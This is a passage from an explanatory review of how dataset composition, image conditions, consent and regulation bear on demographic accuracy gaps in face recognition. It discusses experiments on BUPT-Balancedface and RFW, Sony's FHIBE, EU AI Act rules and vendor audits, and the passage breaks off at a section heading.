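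Figures on skin tone are also hard to compare across datasets. In *Diversity in Faces*, Merler, Ratha and colleagues (2019) compiled the share of lighter-skinned faces in eight datasets and found more than 80% in six of them, with a maximum of 94.6%. They warn that the datasets' makers drew the line between lighter and darker skin in different places. Researchers often reduce even the six-step Fitzpatrick scale to two categories, as *Gender Shades* did. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that other researchers later labeled FairFace's images automatically, using two Fitzpatrick categories.

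Skin tone and ancestry are best recorded together. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested models for several tasks on the FHIBE dataset and found much larger gaps between groups defined by both than between groups defined by either one. Gaps are expected to widen somewhat when groups are smaller and more numerous, but the researchers compared only groups of at least ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons.

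### Equal numbers of what?

BUPT-Balancedface has the same number of people in each category but not the same number of images. Gwilliam and colleagues counted them:

| Category | People | Images | Images per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 7,000 | 324,376 | 46 |
| Asian | 7,000 | 325,475 | 46 |
| Caucasian | 7,000 | 326,484 | 47 |
| Indian | 7,000 | 275,095 | 39 |

They also found that faces fill more of the picture in the Asian and Indian images than in the others. These are the two categories for which Wang and Deng had to find extra photographs through Google, which may explain the difference. Networks usually train on cropped faces, which reduces the effect, but the two sources could also differ in lighting, pose and resolution.

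Wu and Bowyer examined differences in brightness and head pose in datasets that their makers describe as balanced. In three of them, including BUPT-Balancedface, the average brightness of a face ranged from below 10 to above 220 on a scale of 0 to 255, and none of the three controlled head pose. Varied poses are useful for training, but in a test set, a group with more dark or sideways photographs will look harder to recognise than it is.

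The choice of test set can greatly change the measured gaps. Wu and Bowyer set a threshold on white men and compared other groups' false match rates on test sets all drawn from VGGFace2. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, which has equal numbers of people and images per group, Asian women had a false match rate 53 times that of white men. The ratio was 27 on VGGFace2 and 16 on Wu and Bowyer's own test set, which controls pose, brightness and image quality but has very unequal numbers of people. The order of the groups also changed, with Black women having the highest false match rate on Wu and Bowyer's set. Varying the number of people from 50 to 200 per group made no visible difference to the distributions of similarity scores. For testing verification, then, equal photographic conditions matter more than equal numbers of people, although a small group still gives a noisier estimate.

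### Removing wrong identities

Photographs from the web often have the wrong name. Training on such an image teaches the model to match a stranger's face to the named person, and in a test, a correct rejection of the image counts as an error. Wu and Bowyer picked 200 people from VGGFace2 at random and compared the photographs labelled as the same person. The similarity scores had a second peak at the low values typical of two different people, which suggested that many names were wrong.

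To remove wrong images, they ran every photograph through face recognition networks and discarded those whose embeddings lay far from the others in the same person's folder. This removed 49,468 of about 1.29 million images, or 3.8%. The method can leave more errors in the groups that already have the worst data. If a network places the faces of an underrepresented group close together, a photograph of a stranger from that group may be similar enough to stay in the folder.

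Wu and Bowyer list RFW among the test sets whose makers did not clean identities, but Wang and colleagues report cleaning all its images carefully by hand. Some mistakes certainly survived. For example, some people were filed under more than one category, which *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* corrected before using RFW as a test set. The paper's networks were trained on BUPT-Balancedface, which is still a standard choice in 2026.

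### Faces used without asking

IBM released Diversity in Faces in January 2019, less than a year after *Gender Shades* reported errors in IBM's gender classifier. The dataset used the same Flickr archive as FairFace but did not try to equalise groups. Merler and colleagues argued that nobody could build a balanced dataset before deciding how to measure differences between faces, and that age, gender and skin colour were not enough. They therefore recorded ten sets of measurements for each face, including the distances between points on the face, its symmetry and its ITA. Race was not among the ten, although Science News describes the images as annotated by race.

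Merler and colleagues chose the archive partly because many of its photographs have Creative Commons licences, which allow other people to reuse them. FairFace relies on such licences too. But the photographer grants the licence, and neither IBM nor the FairFace team asked the people in the photographs for permission. Xiang and colleagues call it a common mistake to assume that a Creative Commons licence settles questions of privacy. In March 2019 NBC News told several photographers that their pictures were in IBM's dataset, and its report caused a public outcry.

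In 2020, two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and later sued Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which they said had obtained IBM's dataset. The act requires a company to inform people in writing and obtain a written release before it collects a scan of their face geometry. It sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The act does not count a photograph as a biometric identifier, but IBM had also calculated the distances between facial features, which arguably created the face geometry that the act protects. Race and age labels alone would not have done so. In September 2020 a federal judge allowed most of the case against IBM to proceed. Amazon and Microsoft won their cases in 2022 because they had handled the dataset mainly outside Illinois.

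Other datasets were withdrawn without a lawsuit. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 image datasets that researchers have used to study fairness, and found that the makers of seven had withdrawn them. Only four mentioned consent. Withdrawal has limited effect once others have copied the images. Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but many of its photographs are still used in BUPT-Balancedface and RFW.

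Paying people does not guarantee consent either. In October 2019 the *New York Daily News* reported that contractors working for Google had offered $5 gift cards for face scans and had sought out homeless people in Atlanta and others with dark skin. Some workers said their managers had told them to hide the purpose of the scans and describe them as a game. Google wanted the scans so that face unlock on its Pixel 4 phone would work for everyone, but the attempt to include an underrepresented group led the contractors to people who would find it hard to refuse even a small payment. Google suspended the collection after the report.

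### A dataset built on consent

Sony's FHIBE is the most thorough attempt so far to build a face dataset ethically. Commercial data vendors recruited adults around the world, who submitted photographs of themselves and signed a consent form designed to meet EU data protection law. The vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money. If they do, Sony removes their images and tries to replace them with similar ones. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not agreed to appear.

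Participants reported their own age, pronouns, skin tone and ancestry, for which they could select one or more of 20 subregions of the world. Combining these answers produces 1,234 groups, but the median group has only nine images, far too few for a reliable error rate. Sony had specified roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry ended up overrepresented, while older people and lighter skin tones are scarce. The vendors had to exclude residents of Illinois, Texas, Washington and California, presumably because of those states' privacy laws.

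Careful collection was expensive and open to fraud. The vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500. Xiang and colleagues rejected nearly two thirds of them, including 5,855 for problems with consent or copyright forms and 3,848 because the person pictured might not be the sender. Higher payments for groups that were hard to recruit, such as older people, gave others a reason to submit photographs of strangers. Even after this cleaning, a manual search found 14 of 400 sampled people elsewhere online, so some fraud probably remains.

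Checks, legal work and the data platform cost another $450,000, which brings the total to about $74 per published image, not counting the researchers' time. BUPT-Balancedface has about 120 times as many images. Buying that many at the vendors' average price of $10.75 would cost around $13 million, even if none were discarded.

FHIBE could not replace BUPT-Balancedface in any case, because its terms, according to Hutiri and Hoag, forbid training AI models on it. They make one exception for methods that detect or reduce bias, which Sony's *What is FHIBE?* describes as narrow. Developers can therefore use FHIBE to find an accuracy gap, but not as ordinary training data to close one. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026), updated in October, now require everyone who downloaded the dataset from the site to delete it and apply again through Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. A central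 register of users should make it easier to honour withdrawals, which is nearly impossible once a scraped dataset is in circulation.

### Whether inclusion helps the people included

Some critics reject the aim itself. In the 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the technologist Nabil Hassein argued that Black people have little reason to help improve a technology that police will use to watch them. On this view, a system's failure to recognise someone can protect them. Civil rights advocates cited by Science News warn that very accurate recognition could be used to track people indefinitely. Balancing a dataset also adds to the exposure, because it means collecting more faces from the groups already under most scrutiny. Xiang and colleagues call this "hypervisibility". Race labels are also a risk because anyone can use them to train software that sorts people by race.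 Kärkkäinen and Joo note that most companies had stopped selling such classifiers by 2019.

Ketan Kotwal, a face recognition researcher, replies in Science News that a less accurate system is likely to track the wrong people. Police have used the technology despite its errors. Science News counts at least eight wrongful arrests after mistaken matches, including seven of Black men.

Which argument is stronger depends on the use. Better accuracy clearly helps someone whose phone or passport gate fails to recognise them. In a police search, fewer false matches protect innocent people, but the same improvement makes it easier to follow a protester through a crowd. Whether police should run that search is a separate question from how good the training data is. Adding more faces is also not the right fix for every gap. Xiang and colleagues found that three verification networks were less accurate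 for people who use she/her pronouns, and traced this to their more varied hairstyles. They suggest making the networks less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more photographs of the group.

### Using sensitive data to correct bias in the EU

A developer cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing which group each person belongs to. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, forbids processing data about ethnic origin, or biometric data used to identify people, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

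To use this exception, the provider must show that it could not correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", and must record why. It must also secure the data it uses, limit who sees it, keep it from other parties and delete it once the bias is corrected. These rules suit a company that tests its own product, but they rule out publishing a balanced dataset under the exception, so a public collection like FHIBE needs another legal basis, such as consent.

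Under the condition on synthetic data, a provider could no longer claim to need real people's sensitive data to correct a gap if generated faces worked as well. The case for using real faces is stronger when detecting a gap, because someone would still have to check that a system's errors on generated faces match its errors on real ones.

Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. The act counts systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk, but not those that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A company therefore cannot rely on the article to correct bias in a phone's face unlock.

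The European Commission proposed to change this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 4a would replace Article 10(5) and extend the permission to other AI systems and models, and to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it. The condition on synthetic and anonymised data would stay. The proposal also weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", a change that the EU's data protection authorities opposed. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to keep the wider scope but restore the stricter test.

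## Experiments that vary the make-up of the training set

The most direct test of balancing is to train the same network several times, changing only each group's share of the photographs. In theory, equal shares need not give equal error rates, and in these experiments they did not. Some of the smallest accuracy gaps between groups came from mixes that lowered accuracy for every group.

### Balancing by gender

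Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained 42 networks, one for each combination of two web-scraped datasets, three loss functions and seven mixes of men and women. Five of the mixes had equal numbers of people and images and ranged from all women to all men. The most accurate combination used MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, and a margin loss similar to ArcFace's. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it accepted these percentages of same-person pairs from MORPH, a collection of mugshot-style photographs:

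| Training mix | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African American men | African American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 90.91 | 97.71 | 94.79 | 98.35 |
| 75% women | 98.59 | 97.57 | 99.43 | 98.85 |
| Equal | 99.24 | 97.45 | 99.72 | 98.44 |
| 75% men | 99.21 | 96.51 | 99.78 | 98.58 |
| All men | 99.50 | 94.94 | 99.81 | 97.88 |

With equal shares of men and women in the training set, men still scored higher than women in both racial groups. The gap was smallest with 75% women, as it was on the two other test sets. (The paper's abstract reverses this, but its tables and conclusions both give 75% women.) Among Caucasians, the gap narrowed mostly because men's scores fell by 0.65 points compared with equal shares, while women's rose by 0.12. Among African Americans, women gained slightly more than men lost.

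Balancing the training set by discarding data did worse. MS1MV2 has 59,563 men and 22,499 women, according to a gender classifier. When Albiero and colleagues removed men until the numbers were equal and trained with the same loss function, accuracy on MORPH fell for both sexes and the gap widened slightly. On IJB-B, a much harder set of celebrity images, the gap shrank from 26.8 points to 17.7, but only because accuracy fell more for men (from 52.4% to 40.0%) than for women (from 25.7% to 22.3%). With a plain softmax loss, which has no margin and usually gives lower accuracy, removing men raised accuracy for both sexes, so the effect of balancing also depends on the training method.

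Each of the 42 networks was trained only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. The direction of the gender gap is more certain. Men scored higher in 22 of the 24 comparisons made after balancing the training set by removing men. One of the two exceptions was a tie at 0.01%, where the network had failed completely.

### Eighty-nine racial mixes

Wang and Deng built BUPT-Balancedface because they saw uneven training data as a major cause of racial bias. Gwilliam and colleagues used it to test whether equal shares of the four racial categories are best. They drew 89 training sets from it, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. One set had equal shares, and the others ranged from slightly uneven to a single category. They trained an ArcFace network on each set and tested its accuracy on each category in RFW. They measured bias as the variance (the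 squared standard deviation) of the four accuracies.

| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| 75% African, 25% Caucasian | 78.7 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 9.6 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
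| 30% African, 23% each of the others | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |

The mix of 25% African and 75% Asian faces had the lowest variance of all 89 mixes, but it was less accurate than equal shares in every category, with accuracy on Caucasian faces falling by 8.6 points. The mix of 75% African and 25% Caucasian faces had the highest mean accuracy. It beat equal shares in all four categories, although it contained no Asian or Indian faces, and did so again when Gwilliam and colleagues replaced ArcFace's loss with an ordinary classification loss.

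Their main example is the milder mix in the bottom row, which cut the variance from 13.5 with equal shares to 8.2 at the same mean accuracy. This result is fragile. The 22 mixes closest to equal shares had variances from 8.2 to 14.3, with an average of 11.4, so the equal mix probably had an unlucky run and the 30% mix a lucky one. With the ordinary loss, the variances were nearly identical, at 10.9 for equal shares and 11.0 for the 30% mix.

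### A puzzle about Asian and Indian faces

Gwilliam and colleagues also trained networks on one category at a time, using all 7,000 people in that category and repeating each training run five times. The network trained only on Asian faces was right on 71.8% of Asian pairs, while those trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces scored 75.0% and 76.4% on the same pairs. Indian pairs showed the same pattern. Training on no Asian faces should not make a network better at telling Asian people apart, so the problem was probably in the photographs or how they were prepared.

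Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, used the same data, the same loss and the same test. They trained on all 15 possible combinations of the four categories, including each one alone. The two studies can be compared directly where a network was tested on the category that it had learned from:

| Category | Gwilliam and colleagues | Kolla and Savadamuthu |
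|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 89.8 |
| Asian | 71.8 | 89.2 |
| Caucasian | 89.1 | 92.4 |
| Indian | 75.8 | 88.4 |

The results differ by 3 to 4 points for African and Caucasian faces, but by 17 for Asian and 13 for Indian faces, the two categories whose faces fill more of the picture in BUPT-Balancedface. Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face before training, whereas Gwilliam and colleagues describe only resizing the images. When the faces were cropped and aligned, the network trained on Asian faces beat the other three single-category networks on Asian pairs by more than 10 points. Much of the apparent advantage of training on African and Caucasian faces is therefore probably an artefact of image preparation, and the success of the 75% African mix may be one too.

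### Leaving one category out

The combinations also show how much each category depends on its own data. This table compares the network trained on all four categories with one that never saw the category in question:

| Category | Accuracy when included | Accuracy when left out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 94.9 | 83.1 | 11.8 |
| Asian | 94.4 | 85.6 | 8.8 |
| Caucasian | 97.0 | 92.1 | 4.9 |
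| Indian | 95.5 | 92.1 | 3.4 |

Leaving out a category also makes the training set a quarter smaller, but this has little effect, since accuracy on the remaining three categories changed by at most 1.3 points. Kolla and Savadamuthu attribute the differences partly to how closely the categories resemble each other. In their networks' embeddings, African faces were far from all the others, while Caucasian and Indian faces were fairly close together, so training on one of those two transfers better to the other. In terms of Rolf and colleagues' formula, the pooled data helps more with Indian faces than with African ones.

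Leaving out Caucasian faces gave the lowest standard deviation of accuracy across categories in the study, 1.10 compared with 1.13 when training on all four categories (both calculated by dividing by three, not four). It also lowered accuracy in every category, so choosing the training set with the lowest standard deviation would again have meant levelling down.

The sixteenth training set, MS1MV3, has about 5 million photographs of 91,000 people and is 76.3% Caucasian, 14.5% African, 6.6% Asian and 2.6% Indian. Training on it gave higher accuracy than training on the balanced set in all four categories. The gap between the best and worst categories was 2.60 points with both training sets, but the worst category had 1.9 times the error rate of the best after balanced training and 3.7 times after training on MS1MV3. The comparison may overstate the benefit of MS1MV3, because both it and RFW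 come from MS-Celeb-1M and the paper does not mention removing people who appear in both.

### More people or more photographs of each

Gwilliam and colleagues compared two ways of adding 12,500 photographs of one group to a training set. They started with 2,500 people per group and 10 photographs of each person. They then enlarged one group, either by adding 5 more photographs of each person already in it or by adding 1,250 new people with 10 photographs each. Adding photographs of the same people raised accuracy more in all but one pairing of enlarged group and test group.

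This goes against the expectation that an underrepresented group mainly lacks distinct people. One possible reason is that 10 photographs are too few to show how much a single face varies with age, light and expression. If so, adding new people should help more than adding photographs once each person has enough of them, but the experiment did not test larger numbers. BUPT-Balancedface already has about 45 photographs per person.

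### Beyond one dataset and one test

Nearly all this evidence on race comes from BUPT-Balancedface and RFW, which researchers still rely on. *Frequency Matters* (2025) created biased networks by leaving out one category of BUPT-Balancedface at a time, and tested them on RFW. *UFPR-PEs* (2026), which introduces a Brazilian test with self-declared race labels, lists both among the datasets that have shaped the field.

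Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern (2023), in *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition*, tested which findings carry over to other data. They started with people from one category, added people from one category in steps, and retrained the network each time. They did this with three types of network on BUPT-Balancedface and two smaller datasets, VMER and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW). They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, calculated from the similarity scores of same-person and different-person pairs.

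On every dataset, adding people from any category to the training set improved the results for every category, so there was no sign that a network had to give up accuracy on one group to learn another. Adding people from the category with the worst results always helped that category most and narrowed the gaps, while adding people from the category with the best results widened them. On VMER, the best way to improve results for a category was to add people from it, but on BUPT-Balancedface, African and Caucasian training faces helped Asian and Indian test faces more than Asian and Indian training faces did.

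This is the puzzle described above, and Hong and colleagues had built on Gwilliam and colleagues' code. The pattern remained when they controlled for how much of the picture each face fills, so framing cannot fully explain it, though alignment may still matter. VMER is an imperfect benchmark, since its test set has only 24 people per category.

The proportion of women differs between RFW's racial categories, which affects every comparison between them. Kolla and Savadamuthu used a gender classifier to estimate that women make up 1.62% of its African faces, compared with 31.69% of the Asian, 28.16% of the Caucasian and 25.53% of the Indian faces. Verification is usually less accurate for women, so RFW probably overstates accuracy on African faces, and it provides almost no evidence about African women. Four broad racial labels cannot reveal this imbalance, because a dataset can be balanced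 by race and still be badly unbalanced by gender within each race.

Another weakness is that the training sets were small. Each of the 89 mixes had 90,000 photographs, about 2% as many as MS1MV3. On VMER, Hong and colleagues found that adding people from the tested category helped more than adding people from another category, but that this advantage shrank as the training set grew. They could not tell whether the advantage would disappear at commercial scale.

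### Hair and the visible part of the face

A training set with equal shares of each group may still leave an accuracy gap because the groups' photographs differ in other ways. Hairstyle is a well-supported example. According to *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, the visible face fills 25% to 45% of most women's images in the MORPH dataset and 45% to 70% of most men's. Women's hair more often covers the ears and the sides of the face, and their faces are smaller on average.

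To remove this difference from the test images, Albiero and co-workers masked the outer part of every image and matched each woman's photograph with a man's that showed nearly the same area of face. Without retraining, the higher false non-match rate for women disappeared among African Americans and Caucasians and shrank among Asians. The network had been trained on a dataset with far more men than women, so that imbalance did not cause women's false non-matches on these images. Women still had a higher false match rate, because embeddings of two different women tend to be closer together than those of two different men.

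The same review covers two explanations that had less support. Matching men and women on face height or shape left the gap unchanged. Darker skin also had no clear effect on false matches among African American men. Skin tones in the pairs just above the usual threshold were much like those in average pairs. That comparison included almost nobody with light skin, so it cannot rule out a difference between light and dark skin.

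Matching the visible area of the face helps less on photographs from the web. Wu and Bowyer found that it reduced the difference between men's and women's same-person scores by 24% on average, by 45% for Asian faces and not at all for Indian faces. The difference between the sexes in different-person scores shrank among Black people but grew among Indian and White people.

### Facial hair

The cleanest composition experiment concerns beards and moustaches, because it keeps the same people in every training set. Ozturk, Wu and Bowyer (2024), in *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced*, found 5,000 men with at least 12 clean-shaven photographs and 12 with facial hair. They chose 12 photographs of each man, varied the share with facial hair from none to all, and always added the same 60,000 photographs of women. They trained five networks for each mix and measured how well the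 networks separated same-person scores from different-person scores:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{same}}-\mu_{\text{different}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{same}}+\sigma^2_{\text{different}})/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, so a higher $d'$ means fewer errors. On MORPH, the results for three of the mixes were:

| Test pairs | No facial hair in training | Half | All |
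|---|---|---|---|
| African American, both shaven | 5.17 | 5.18 | 5.12 |
| African American, one shaven | 5.29 | 5.36 | 5.19 |
| African American, neither shaven | 5.75 | 6.00 | 5.91 |
| Caucasian, both shaven | 5.35 | 5.34 | 5.16 |
| Caucasian, one shaven | 4.76 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| Caucasian, neither shaven | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.50 |

Balancing the training set helped most on the hardest pairs, in which a Caucasian man has facial hair in only one of the two photographs. No mix removed the differences between types of pair. Larger training sets raised every $d'$ but widened the differences. After training on 12 million images, the best type of pair had a $d'$ of 11.01 and the worst 7.95.

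The table also shows that Caucasian men did better when they were clean-shaven in both photographs, while African American men did better when either photograph showed facial hair. The same network could therefore do better on one group or the other depending on how many men in the test set have beards.

Ozturk and colleagues also built training sets in which half the men were always clean-shaven and the other half never were. These gave worse results than sets in which each man appeared both clean-shaven and with facial hair. Variation within each person's photographs therefore matters, as does variation across the dataset, which fits the finding that extra photographs of the same people can be valuable.

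### Pose, brightness and image quality

Image quality also differs between groups. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the images in BUPT-Balancedface with an automatic quality measure. African faces had the highest average at 71.6 and Asian faces the lowest at 66.6. This difference may help explain why the networks trained with African faces had smaller gaps. They caution that the quality measure is a trained network and may be biased.

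To equalise photographic conditions in their test set, Wu and Bowyer kept only faces turned or tilted by at most 20 degrees, with medium brightness and adequate quality. They name age and the visible area of the face as further factors to balance. They made a test from the less clear half of the remaining images, with 90 people in each of eight groups, and applied the same threshold to everybody.

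The gaps remained despite these controls. Across five publicly available networks, the acceptance rate for same-person pairs was on average 15 percentage points lower for Asian women than for White men. With the strongest network, the difference was 8.8 points (90.0% versus 98.8%). Women did worse than men by 11.6 points among Asians and 6 among White people, but by only 1.4 among Black people and 0.5 among Indians. Because the gender gap varies so much by race, a single figure for all women or all Asians hides how poor the result is for Asian women.

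### Wrong names in the training data

Mislabelled photographs can ruin a comparison of training mixes. Albiero and colleagues trained networks on the VGGFace2 dataset with the margin loss, and these accepted only about 0.01% of same-person pairs on IJB-B, for men and women alike. They first suspected that VGGFace2 had too few people. To check, they trained on the same number of people from the manually cleaned MS1MV2, with only about a fifth as many images, and accuracy rose to 41.87% for men and 20.58% for women. They concluded that the number of people was not the problem and instead suspected wrong names in VGGFace2, combined with poor-quality test images.

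The margin probably makes wrong names more damaging, because it pulls each photograph harder towards the named person. If wrong names are more common in one group, balancing the number of people across groups still leaves that group with worse training data.

### Correlations that survive balancing

In attribute classification, balancing can fail because a dataset's labels do not cover everything in the picture. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that recognise activities such as cooking in imSitu, a set of photographs of people. The researchers removed images until each activity had as many men as women. They then trained a second classifier, the attacker, to guess the person's gender from the first network's activity scores. If those scores carried no information about gender, the attacker would be right half the time.

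The attacker guessed gender correctly 76.9% of the time before balancing and 74.8% afterwards. An attacker given only the balanced labels was right just 54.0% of the time, so the network must have picked up signs of gender that the labels did not contain. The paper gives the example of a training set in which children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men. A network may then use a child as evidence of cooking and predict cooking more often for women, even though men and women cook equally often in the training set.

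The size of the effect is uncertain because the attacker was given the network's detailed numerical scores but only yes-or-no labels from the dataset. Detailed scores can reveal gender even when the final predictions are fair. Balancing also cut the training set from 24,301 photographs to 14,684, and the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

An adversarial method did better. It trains a network to recognise the activity while making it hard for another network to predict gender from the first network's internal features. On imSitu and a second dataset, this reduced the excess information about gender by 53% to 67% and lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points.

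### Changing the training method as well

Face recognition researchers have also combined balanced data with new loss functions. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, from August 2026, supplements ArcFace's loss with one that compares embeddings with each other, as a deployed system does. In its most consistent version, the added loss pulls together photographs of the same person and pushes each face away from the ten most similar faces of other people of the same racial category in the current batch, because those pairs are the most likely to cause false matches.

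The paper measures inequality in false match rates with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when one group has all the false matches. For four groups with false match rates $f_1$ to $f_4$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|f_i-f_j|}{3(f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4)}$$

The researchers trained 50-layer networks on BUPT-Balancedface and on BUPT-Globalface, which is larger and unbalanced:

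| Training set | Test set | ArcFace alone | With the added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | RFW | 0.637 | 0.577 |
| Balanced | BFW | 0.440 | 0.418 |
| Balanced | VGGFace2 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| Unbalanced | RFW | 0.637 | 0.455 |
| Unbalanced | BFW | 0.820 | 0.662 |

Balanced training left considerable inequality on every test. With ArcFace alone, it produced less inequality in false matches than unbalanced training on BFW and the same amount on RFW. Unbalanced training produced less inequality in false non-matches on both tests. The added loss reduced inequality in false matches in all five rows and barely changed the share of same-person pairs accepted.

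However, the RFW figures deserve little weight. Every value the paper gives for this test is very close to an odd multiple of 1/33, as the formula would produce with only 11 false matches in total. If these were split 7, 2, 2 and 0 across the four groups, $G$ would be 0.636. Moving one false match from the worst group to a middle group would lower $G$ to 0.576, a drop equal to the whole improvement in the first row. Other recent work on RFW does find the same group worst off. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) found that false match rates were highest for African faces and lowest for Caucasian faces at every resolution reported.

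VGGFace2 gives a steadier measurement because the researchers compared every pair of its test photographs showing people of the same race and gender. The improvement on VGGFace2 was small, from 0.789 to 0.767 with the 50-layer network and from 0.865 to 0.798 with a 100-layer network. With ArcFace alone, increasing the layers from 50 to 100 reduced the standard deviation of accuracy on RFW from 0.93 to 0.67, but inequality in false matches rose on all three test sets.

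## What deployed systems show

Audits of commercial products test the systems that people use, but vendors keep their training data secret, so auditors can usually only send in photographs and score the answers. As a result, auditors can measure an accuracy gap much better than they can explain it.

### Re-testing the vendors named in Gender Shades

In December 2017, the *Gender Shades* auditors sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++, whose gender classifiers made most errors on darker-skinned women. All three companies soon released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits. They added products from Amazon and from Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had covered. The products misclassified these percentages of faces:

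| Product | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 0.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 | Not tested | 8.7 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 | Not tested | 6.6 |

The gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Errors on lighter-skinned men stayed the same or fell slightly, so the gaps did not narrow because accuracy got worse for that group. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate with every product.

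Raji and Buolamwini argue that being publicly named pushed the three companies to improve. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos only weakly supports this. Nobody ran the test on those two companies' products in 2017, so the products may have improved just as much from a worse starting point.

Error rates also depend on which answers are counted. On its own replica of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors had found 17.0%. IBM counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which excludes many hard cases. The replica also shows that a company could have tuned its product to portraits of politicians, even though the auditors had not shared their images.

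### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had cut error rates by a factor of up to 20 for darker-skinned men and women, and by a factor of nine for all women. The independent re-test found a smaller reduction for darker-skinned women, by a factor of about 14.

Microsoft's engineers had expanded and revised their training and test datasets, started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. In 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* credited the gain in accuracy to balanced datasets, but Microsoft's account doesn't separate the effects of the data and the classifier. The revised test data could also have helped by letting engineers choose the version of the classifier that made the fewest errors on darker-skinned women.

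To isolate the effect of the data, Microsoft would have had to train the old classifier on the new photographs and publish the result. Controlled experiments on training-set composition make this kind of comparison, but with research networks instead of products.

### NIST's 2019 study of face recognition

The re-test covered only gender classification. The largest body of evidence on face recognition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that developers submit voluntarily. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) reports tests of 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were mugshots, portraits from visa and immigration applications, and pictures of travellers entering the United States. Only the mugshots had race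 labels. For the rest, the researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute and included only 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

Each algorithm was tested with a single threshold for everyone, as operators do. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. In application portraits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men.

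False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and how the groups ranked depended on the type of photograph. In mugshots, which follow a standard set-up, Black faces had the lowest rates. In the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. Training data alone cannot explain this reversal. Differences in lighting are a likely reason, though African Americans and people born in Africa are also different populations.

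*Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) describes a related test in which eleven commercial systems photographed 363 people. For people with darker skin, the systems took longer to capture an image and gave lower similarity scores to two photographs of the same person. Better cameras and lighting may reduce such errors more than additional training data would.

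NIST's ratios compare error rates, but some press accounts misreported them as ratios of accuracy. Science News, for example, wrote that verification algorithms had "a tenth to a hundredth of the accuracy" on Asian and Black faces compared with white ones. If an algorithm falsely matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of white people and 1 in 1,000 pairs of Black people, its false match rates differ by a factor of 100, but it still correctly rejects 99.999% of the first group's pairs and 99.9% of the second's.

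### The clue from algorithms developed in China

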